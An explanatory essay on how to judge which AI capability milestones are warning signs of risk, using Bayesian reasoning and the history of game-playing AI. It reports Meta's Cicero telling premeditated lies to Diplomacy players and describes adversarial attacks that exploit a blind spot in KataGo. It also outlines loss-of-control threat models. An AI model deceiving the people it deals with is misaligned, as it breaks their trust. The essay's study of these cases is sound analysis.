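# Which AI capability milestones should count as warning signs for risk

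## What would make a capability milestone a warning sign?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have overtaken the best human specialists at one task after another, including chess in 1997, the board game Go in 2016 and, a few years later, predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers and governments watch such results partly for signs that AI is becoming dangerous. Most of the results alarmed almost nobody, often with good reason, since a machine that wins at chess may be unable to do anything else. It is hard to decide, ideally in advance, which results should change estimates of the risk.

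A capability milestone is a stated task or level of performance that an AI system either has or has not reached, such as beating a world champion or passing a bar exam. Superhuman performance means doing better than the best human specialists on a defined task, regardless of how many other tasks the system can do. Generality is the range of different tasks that one system can do without its makers rebuilding it for each. A narrow system performs well only in the domain it was built or trained for. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by both performance and generality. It places AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in the top class for performance but classifies it as narrow. It classifies ChatGPT, as it was in September 2023, as general but places it in the lowest performance class that counts as AI. Only AlphaFold is superhuman,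 but that does not settle which of the two deserved more worry.

A capability milestone is a warning sign if reaching it should raise people's estimate of serious risk enough to change what they do. A warning shot is an incident in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Usage varies a lot. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a list of cases from other technologies, includes definitions under which a warning sign is any event that actually increases concern and a warning shot requires a global catastrophe.

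A large public reaction doesn't by itself show that a milestone should count as a warning sign, because people can be alarmed by the wrong thing. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was a capability milestone of 1997 that harmed nobody. AI Impacts rates Dolly's relevance to genetically modified organisms as low, yet lists the cloning among the events behind a double-digit rise in European opposition to such organisms. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also caused alarm, but in that case scientists had predicted the damage, measurements tied it to a particular family of chemicals, and a treaty to phase them out followed within two years.

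The serious risks at issue are misuse, loss of human control, and progress too fast to manage. Misuse means people doing harm with AI that they could not have done without it. Participants at a 2025 meeting in the US Capitol, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), worried about non-experts developing weapons of mass destruction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Progress is too fast to manage when new abilities arrive before anyone can test for them or agree on rules. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI agents, with little human help, improve within about a year to the point where they could disrupt key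 government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. A milestone can be relevant to one of these risks and barely relevant to the others. For example, expert skill in virology matters for misuse but is little help in predicting how fast AI research will go.

### Dangerous in itself, or evidence of danger

Some milestones are warning signs because the ability itself is dangerous. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is worrying regardless of where AI is heading, even if the model is good at little else. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues against waiting for AI that can do everything a human can, because a few specific capabilities are enough for a catastrophe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that a model with such capabilities is a concern as soon as it exists, whether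 or not anyone is selling it.

They also concede that practical barriers affect how much an attacker gains. A novice with perfect instructions may still lack the materials or manual skill for laboratory work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, useful because it is easier to measure than the risk itself. Several developers have based safety policies on that proxy by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that specified safeguards must be in place.

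Other milestones, such as proving a mathematical theorem, are harmless in themselves but can still be warning signs if reaching them suggests that dangerous abilities are near. A milestone chosen in advance for this purpose is called a canary.

A harmless ability is sometimes a component of a dangerous one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a catalogue of such "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a model must have before it can have a high-impact one. If a component really is necessary, its absence rules out the dangerous ability. Its presence is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the other components. A harmless ability and a dangerous one can also have a common cause. An improvement in general reasoning that lets a model solve a hard puzzle might also let it plan a cyberattack, although no attack involves solving that puzzle. This kind of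 connection is easy to assert but hard to check, and most of the argument about famous AI results is about whether it holds.

### How much a milestone proves

Intelligence analysts have faced the same problem. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a procedure for weighing reports against two hypotheses, that war is imminent and that it is not. A report is "diagnostic" if it is more likely to appear under one hypothesis than the other. For each new report, the analysts judged only the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the report if war is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if war is not. A computer stored and updated the running estimate, so the analysts did not have to keep restating how likely they thought war was.

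The same reasoning applies to AI milestones. Suppose someone puts the chance that dangerous AI is near, say within two years, at 10%. Then a laboratory announces a milestone. This person thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing it by now if danger is near, and 60% if it is not.

In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, danger is near in 100, and the milestone appears in 90 of those. It also appears in 540 of the 900 situations where danger is not near. Danger is therefore near in 90 of the 630 situations with the milestone, or about 14%. The news should raise this person's estimate only from 10% to about 14%, even though the milestone appears in 90% of the situations where danger is near.

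If the milestone had only a 10% chance of appearing when danger is not near, it would appear in 90 of the 900 harmless situations and 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. The chance of danger when the milestone appears would then rise to 50%.

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 (90 divided by 60) gives 1 to 6, and multiplying by 9 (90 divided by 10) gives even odds.

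| Chance of the milestone if danger is near | Chance if danger is not near | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 9% | 6% | 1.5 | 14% |

People get the last row wrong. It describes a very hard milestone that would probably not have appeared yet in either kind of world. Reaching it would attract a lot of attention, but its difficulty cuts both chances by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1.5 and the estimate still rises only to 14%. A milestone is informative if it is much less likely in a world without danger than in a world with it, regardless of how difficult or famous it is.

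Nobody can look these percentages up, because there is only one history of AI and no table of how often a given feat occurs in harmless worlds. In practice, we can instead ask how a system could reach the milestone *without* having anything like the dangerous abilities. Every plausible route raises the second percentage. Searching through enormous numbers of possible moves turned out to be an excellent route for chess.

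Several milestones together can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose two milestones each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the first raises the estimate from 10% to 25% and the second raises it to 50%. If the second was certain to follow the first in either kind of world, the estimate stays at 25%. For the same reason, twenty records in a year may provide no more evidence than one.

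Milestones that nobody has reached are evidence too. In the first example, not seeing the milestone would cut the estimate from 10% to under 3%. So a milestone that is nearly useless as a warning can still provide some reassurance if people have seriously tried to reach it and failed.

### Lead time and the price of being wrong

A capability milestone is useful as a warning sign only if its lead time, the time between the milestone and the danger it warns of, is long enough for people to notice it and respond. If testers need three months to confirm a result and a safeguard then takes a year to build, the milestone has to come at least fifteen months before the danger.

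Testing adds a further delay. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an evaluator who ranks tests by the severity of the danger they detect and uses the most severe danger found so far as the estimate. In this model, a test can miss a danger but never finds one that isn't there, so the estimate is a lower bound. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of having noticed that a system has crossed a line is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the line the system has gone.

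When a system crosses the line, d is zero, and so is the chance that the crossing has been detected. With k set to 1, the system has to go about 0.7 units past the line before the chance of detection reaches 50%, and 2.3 units before it reaches 90%. Real tests can also overstate a system's capability, for instance when the answers have leaked into its training data, and real dangers don't fall on a single scale. Still, the model gives a good reason to set the alarm below the level where the danger starts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that flags when a critical level may be reached before the next round of tests.

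Earlier milestones tend to be weaker warning signs, because the further a milestone is from the danger, the more ways there are for a system to reach it and then advance no further. Is it ever worth acting on a weak sign?

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for when a forecast justifies a precaution. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, while going without it costs the loss L with probability p, or pL on average, so acting is cheaper when p is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and advise taking it whenever the probability of the event exceeds 0.1. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* notes that users with more to lose relative to the cost of protection should act on smaller chances. If $4,000 of overtime for a snow crew would prevent $1 million of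 losses, the crew should turn out whenever the chance of snow is above 0.4%.

Go back to the weak milestone that moved the estimate from 10% to 14%, and suppose that the loss is 100 units and a precaution costs 12. Before the milestone the expected loss was 10, so the precaution wasn't worth buying. Afterwards the expected loss is about 14, and it is. A precaution that costs 40 is still a bad buy at 14% and becomes a good one only at 50%. The same milestone is a warning sign for one decision and not for the other. (All this assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents half, the probability needed to justify it doubles, and 14% no longer justifies even the cheap one.)

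A milestone can produce a false alarm, which is a warning without a danger, or a miss, which is a danger without a warning. In the 1,000 imagined situations, the weak milestone produces 540 false alarms and the strong one produces 90, with 10 misses each. False alarms waste precautions and also make people stop listening to warnings. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes this loss of trust in its estimate of a forecast's value.

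Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Sarma and colleagues point out that one could justify almost any amount of precaution by arguing that a catastrophe is so much worse than some wasted regulation. They add that the harms of acting too early are real but hard to see, such as rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or research that nobody ever starts.

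The cost-loss rule avoids some of this by weighing each measure separately. The Federation of American Scientists reports strong agreement at its meeting on "no-regrets" actions, such as building the government's capacity to plan for advanced AI and understand it technically. A weak sign is enough to justify these actions because they cost little compared with the possible loss and would be useful anyway. Halting AI development would need a much stronger sign because it would cost a great deal.

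### What a good milestone looks like

A good milestone is clear enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether a system had reached it. Someone must be able to assess it in practice. It has to come early enough to leave time for a response and be hard to reach by a shortcut.

These requirements can conflict. Sarma and colleagues suggest, as one trigger for rethinking plans, AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. This is highly relevant to the risk of progress too fast to manage, and it specifies a threshold. But someone has to decide what counts as half of research, and the laboratories are best placed to track it. Exams have the opposite problem. They are easy to mark, which is much of their appeal, but their questions are short and contain most of the information needed to answer them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could pass a bar exam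 while lacking the memory and reliability that practising law requires. The exam is a fair proxy for the job when the candidate is human, because people who can pass it can usually learn to practise law, but that isn't guaranteed for a machine.

Stunts can satisfy loosely worded milestones, even ones that sound like tests of sustained creative thought. For example, a program called Racter met the milestone "an AI publishes a book" in 1984 with a volume of amusing near-nonsense that sold because a computer author was a novelty.

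*Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and everyone decides that it never required intelligence after all. Sometimes this revision is just an excuse, but people may also have learned that the test had a shortcut, which means the milestone was always more likely in a harmless world than anyone had thought. It is hard for outsiders to tell the difference. Writing down both percentages beforehand, along with the shortcuts that would void the result, makes it harder to pass off an excuse as an honest revision.

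Tests based on real work leave less room for shortcuts. Evaluators could take a random sample of open problem reports from public software projects, have an AI system write a fix for each, and count how many the maintainers accept. They could set the pass mark as high as they like, and the fixes would be useful. Some fixes would still be trivial, such as correcting spelling in the documentation, so the sample would have to favour problems that take a skilled programmer days or weeks. Scores would also be hard to compare over time. Once AI systems routinely fix the easier problems, the ones still open are those that AI can't fix, so a better system could get a lower score.

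## Why were superhuman results in games and other narrow tasks not read as danger?

A few people, such as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, took the superhuman result at Go as a warning, but most observers stayed calm about it, as they did about results in chess, poker and predicting protein shapes. Social pressures explain some of this calm, but there were also real arguments for it. Each program could do only its own task, a game program's moves changed nothing outside the game, and games are much easier to learn than the real world. Chess had also turned out not to need general intelligence.

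These arguments are mostly true, but some are about the program and others only about the task. That difference affects how reassuring they are when a new program appears. Knowing how the programs worked helps to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

### Deep Blue and the shortcut in chess

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. It chose each move by searching through possible sequences of moves and replies from the current position. A formula, which engineers had designed by hand with help from grandmasters, scored the position at the end of each sequence by adding up features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. Deep Blue then worked backwards from the scores to pick its move, assuming that each side would always choose the move that was best for itself.

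Alpha-beta pruning made this feasible. Suppose the search has already shown that move A leads to a score of at least +1, and then finds a reply to move B that leaves Deep Blue at −2. It can skip the other replies to B, because B can score no higher than −2 and A is better than that.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve half-moves ahead without pruning means examining about 35^12 positions. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years. Perfect pruning reduces the number to about 2 × 35^6, which Deep Blue could have examined in less than twenty seconds.

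People had expected a chess champion to have broader intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat every human player, and that such a program might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. He changed his mind in 1996, after Deep Blue won one game in an earlier match against Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he had decided that a machine could play good chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

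According to a history of game-playing machines on the technology site HackerNoon, many AI researchers found Deep Blue's victory disappointing because they had hoped to see general intelligence win and got brute force instead. Hofstadter's revision was fair, because anyone could inspect Deep Blue's method and see how little else it could do. Its search was very fast, but it depended on rules and a formula specific to chess.

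### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

This approach worked poorly for Go. With about 250 legal moves in a typical position, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed about four weeks per move to look twelve half-moves ahead, even with perfect pruning. Nobody knew how to write the scoring formula either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on machine learning and games, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked.

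AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to judge Go positions from examples. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then trained another to predict the winner from any position. During a game, AlphaGo used one network to pick out moves worth searching and the other to help judge where those moves led.

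AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, a result people had thought was at least a decade away. In that match, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so brute force alone could no longer explain the result. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

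AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and ran the following loop.

1. A network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and a value, *v*, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.
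2. A tree search improves on the network's guess by running 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path of moves, favouring those that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search averages that estimate into the record of every move on the path. The share of simulations that went through each available move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.
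3. The program plays a move drawn from **π**, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves towards **π** and *v* moves towards *z*. The adjusted network plays the next games.

If the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 20%, but 480 of the 800 simulations go through it, the search has raised the figure to 60%. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest such a sacrifice next time. The next search starts from a better guess and gets further with the same number of simulations, which is how the program can improve without a teacher.

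Training minimises a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 for a position and the player went on to win, the term is 0.64. If it had predicted 0.9, the term would be 0.01.

The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** measures how badly the network's move probabilities match those from the search. It multiplies the logarithm of each probability in **p** by the corresponding probability in **π**, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If a position has two moves and the search gives them 60% and 40%, a network that guessed 20% and 80% scores about 1.05. A network that guessed 60% and 40% scores about 0.67, the lowest possible score here.

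The term *c*‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a constant, *c*. It penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

AlphaZero trained on chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. Silver and colleagues then matched it against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while searching 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go, 60 games to 40. Chess programmers complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. The next year, DeepMind published a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

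### What games supply for free

The loop relies on several conditions that board games meet and most other activities don't. The search needs an exact simulator, because it has to know what position each imagined move produces. AlphaZero had one because it was given perfect knowledge of the rules. The rules also have to stay fixed, or experience from the early games goes out of date. The network needs a clear final score to learn from, and the program needs unlimited retries without penalty. At about 80 moves a game and 800 simulations a move, AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess come to almost three trillion imagined lines of play.

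Unlike a game-playing system, a company deciding whether to enter a new market has no exact simulator of its customers and competitors, and it can't retry the decision 44 million times. The law may also change halfway through, and the managers may argue for years about whether the decision was a success.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, made much the same point to the news site VentureBeat in December 2018, in remarks reposted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*. He called board games "quite easy in some ways" because the rules for getting from one state to the next are well specified and easy to learn. He said the real world is much trickier to figure out, but a system has to figure it out in order to plan.

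This was a good reason to think that AlphaZero wouldn't soon be able to run a company, but a weaker reason to stay calm in the long run, because researchers could work on the obstacles it listed, and Hassabis's own company was doing so. Within a year DeepMind had built MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go but searched with a learned model of the game instead of an exact simulator. It still needed a clear score and a huge number of retries. Silver and colleagues had already written in 2016 that AlphaGo offered hope of human-level performance in other seemingly intractable domains.

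### Hidden information, long games and negotiation

Researchers also moved on to games that lack some of these conveniences. In Dota 2, a team video game, each side can see only part of the map, and a match involves about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game through ten months of self-play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0.

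The rules of Dota 2 change because its publisher keeps updating it. OpenAI Five's developers switched it to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG. They didn't have time to retrain it from scratch, so they used methods they had already developed for adapting the trained network to a changed game without losing its skill. The final score alone also gave the system too little to learn from, so they added rewards for things like collecting resources.

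The win came with restrictions. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts determined the order in which it bought items. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of those before the end. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. That rating doesn't show that it could beat the best professionals, though people often list AlphaStar with the superhuman results. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that a program exploring on its own is very unlikely to find a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps, so the researchers first trained AlphaStar on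 recordings of human games. They also trained some programs purely to find weaknesses in the main ones. AlphaStar played its rated games under an anonymous account, and the researchers note that this didn't directly test whether someone could learn to exploit it over repeated games. DeepMind (2019) nonetheless expected that the methods could be useful in many other domains.

Poker has hidden cards and bluffing, and Fortune (2019) described it as much closer to most real-world decisions than chess or Go. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm) presented Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus developed a general strategy by playing against copies of itself, then searched for improvements to that strategy during each hand.

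Carnegie Mellon University, where the work began, reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against 13 professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at the game. With chips valued at a dollar each, it won about $5 a hand, or about $1,000 an hour, according to Facebook AI, a partner in the project. It won without the guarantee available in two-player poker, where a good enough strategy can't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that with six players, nobody knows an efficient method for finding even the usual substitute, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

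A poker bluff is a bet that can mislead opponents only about the cards. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private messages, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, which combined a language model trained on players' messages with a program that planned moves. Cicero played Diplomacy well, but was well short of superhuman. In 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

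Cicero still worried people in a way that AlphaZero hadn't. Meta had designed it to be largely honest, but a 2023 survey of AI deception by Park, Goldstein and colleagues found premeditated lies in its games. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Another time, after its servers had gone down for ten minutes, it explained its absence by telling another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

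People were troubled by the kind of skill a program showed. A program that merely did well at Diplomacy was more relevant to misuse than one that beat every human at Go, because getting a stranger to believe a false message, unlike surrounding stones on a board, is useful in fraud and politics.

### How an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program

By 2022, Go programs were known to be far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

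The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker beat KataGo despite being so bad at Go that human amateurs defeat it easily. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo's network misjudges these rings. For most of the game, it typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

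People can also use this method without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned it from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server more than 90% of the time. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine free stones. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the method successfully against several more of the top programs.

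KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings in them. This soon stopped the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
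| Training on known ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds, with a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

All five of these attackers used some version of the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions a move. The defences helped a bit. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions a move won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096, and training a program to resist any one fixed attack takes little compute. But KataGo didn't learn the general lesson even after seeing a great many examples of the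 ring, which an experienced player can easily tell a novice how to avoid.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. A rating system can't represent this cycle because it places all players on a single scale of skill. "Superhuman" in Go therefore means better than the best humans when opponents are trying to play good Go. A superhuman program can still lose, and it can make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

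That is somewhat reassuring, since a system that outclasses people on average may still have a weakness they can exploit. But Wang and colleagues needed a fixed copy of KataGo to attack and roughly 2,200 days of processor time. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. People facing a hostile AI system might not have such a copy or enough time. Hidden weaknesses are also dangerous in a system that drives cars or trades shares. The attacks also came too late to explain why people were calm about AlphaGo in 2016.

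### AlphaFold had large effects and caused little alarm

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version of its program AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory results. DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins by 2022. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

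This superhuman result had obvious effects outside the test, but it still caused little alarm. That suggests the harmlessness of board games was never the only reason people stayed calm.

AlphaFold also lacked most of what AlphaZero relied on. It had no exact simulator of folding, and self-play doesn't apply to proteins. It learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. It did have a clear score, because a predicted shape could be compared with the measured one. Superhuman performance evidently doesn't require anything like a game if there are enough questions with known answers.

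The better reason for calm was that AlphaFold only takes a protein's sequence and returns the positions of its atoms. It doesn't decide which protein to look at next, order chemicals or pursue a plan, and human scientists choose what to do with its answers. That would be true however important proteins turned out to be.

This is strong reassurance about loss of human control but weaker reassurance about misuse, because a malicious person can supply the aims that the program lacks. Knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of making a weapon, but it could help. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 30 outside experts, including some in security, about releasing the predictions.

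### Which reasons were about the program?

The claim that these programs could do nothing else was true of the programs themselves. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy trained on chess couldn't play shogi. But the same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, with the same network design and almost the same settings. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program could be both general and strong.

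The chess, shogi and Go results were modest evidence of danger, since these games have an exact simulator, fixed rules and a clear score, and a program can start over after losing. But the methods were also used outside games. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on a computing platform that OpenAI had also used to train a robot hand. In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model and a proof checker to make AlphaProof, which helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

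In 2017, people could look at AlphaZero's trained network and safely conclude that it was not dangerous. The method used to train it was more significant for predicting what AI would be able to do ten years later. Deep Blue had offered very little evidence about future AI, because so much of its strength came from chess knowledge that people had put in by hand.

The claim that nothing happens outside the game is about the task rather than the AI's ability. Deep Blue's moves were harmless because the machine was connected to a chessboard. This kind of reason can stop being true without any improvement in the AI, if someone uses the same skill for something else. Poker is an example. Most of Pluribus's code came from a university laboratory that had licensed its game-solving software exclusively to two companies, according to the forum post *Let's Read*. One of them, Strategy Robot, works on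 defence and intelligence applications.

Hassabis's point about the ease of games was also about the task, and it was a sound reason not to expect AlphaZero's results to be repeated quickly in business or politics. It doesn't cover tasks outside games that have the same conveniences, such as programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof as many times as anyone likes.

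Another reason is that chess turned out not to need general intelligence. People learned this by looking at the program, but it is a fact about the game, and it justifies giving very little weight to a win at chess. The same was true of Go and protein folding, and each new example is less reassuring. If machines can do one difficult thing after another without general intelligence, they may be able to do some dangerous things without it too.

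Facts about one task are also of little use in judging the risk of a system that can do many. Some language models of 2023 could play a decent game of chess. Chess was still harmless for the same reasons as in 1997, but those reasons were no guide to the risks of a model that could also write software and answer questions about chemistry. Hofstadter changed his mind again that year, saying in an interview that these models had undermined some of his most basic beliefs and that he found them terrifying.

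## Which milestones were named in advance as warnings, and what happened?

Hofstadter changed his mind after language models had already surprised him, but Yudkowsky named a warning sign in advance. He told people privately that he would treat a neural network performing far above the trend at Go as a warning. On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that powerful AI might be close, while Deep Blue's victory at chess and robotic cars were not.

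Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo's result as evidence about how hard the whole problem of AI was, and didn't claim that AlphaGo's own method would become the dangerous one. Human masters play Go largely by intuition, which they can acquire because human brains generalise well from experience. If a neural network could acquire something similar, he argued, then perhaps human intelligence was not very complicated and existing algorithms already included some of its foundations. He saw an earlier sign in a single network design that had learned to play many old Atari video games. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machine programming, short of human level but achieving things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI.

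In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a 2016 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that this argument "proves too much" because it would have raised false alarms about earlier programs. When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, someone could have called search the foundation of intelligence and the rest engineering. When Go programs reached a strong amateur level by older methods, someone could have said that professionals have the same kind of brain as amateurs, so the rest would follow. The commenter added that people can learn from a single example, from weak feedback and in constantly changing surroundings, and that nobody could get neural networks to do this without a great deal of engineering for each task.

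Another commenter replied that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that had mastered images and then Go might soon master everything. The objector answered that a laptop uses the same circuitry for spreadsheets and video games, but that this doesn't make either kind of software easy to write.

The objector was right that AlphaGo had none of the abilities on the list. But within about four years, another AI system had one of them, at least for text. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 picked up many new text tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

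### Did AlphaGo break a trend?

Yudkowsky's alarm depended partly on AlphaGo being far ahead of schedule. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that much of the apparent jump came from hardware and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The smallest version that DeepMind tested used 48 processors and one graphics chip, and it was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 on the weakest hardware to well over 3,000 on the strongest. On Go players' rating scale, a gap of 800 points means that the weaker side wins about one game in a hundred.

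DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival program at Facebook had one or two. The claim that the victory came a decade early rested on a few experts' guesses. The year before, Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of past improvement and predicted that it would take four years, which was one year off.

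If Brundage is right, AlphaGo was weaker evidence of a sudden change than Yudkowsky thought, because it partly reflected a rich company deciding to try. But Brundage also concluded that the range from amateur to professional may be quite narrow, since a program had crossed it on extra hardware alone. Atari programs had been roughly level with people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before going far past them. A warning sign defined as "about as good as a person" might therefore provide very little lead time.

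The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned Go without any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used it as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had long argued about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because useful skill depends on knowledge that cultures accumulate slowly and on components that many different firms build. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and had surpassed that knowledge after three days of training. He added that a single laboratory had built it, with a simpler design than its predecessor's. He admitted that he too would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

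Hanson replied that computer science had already produced many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real problems still needed complicated combinations of such tools, and that finding another one was little evidence of whether a few of them would ever be enough.

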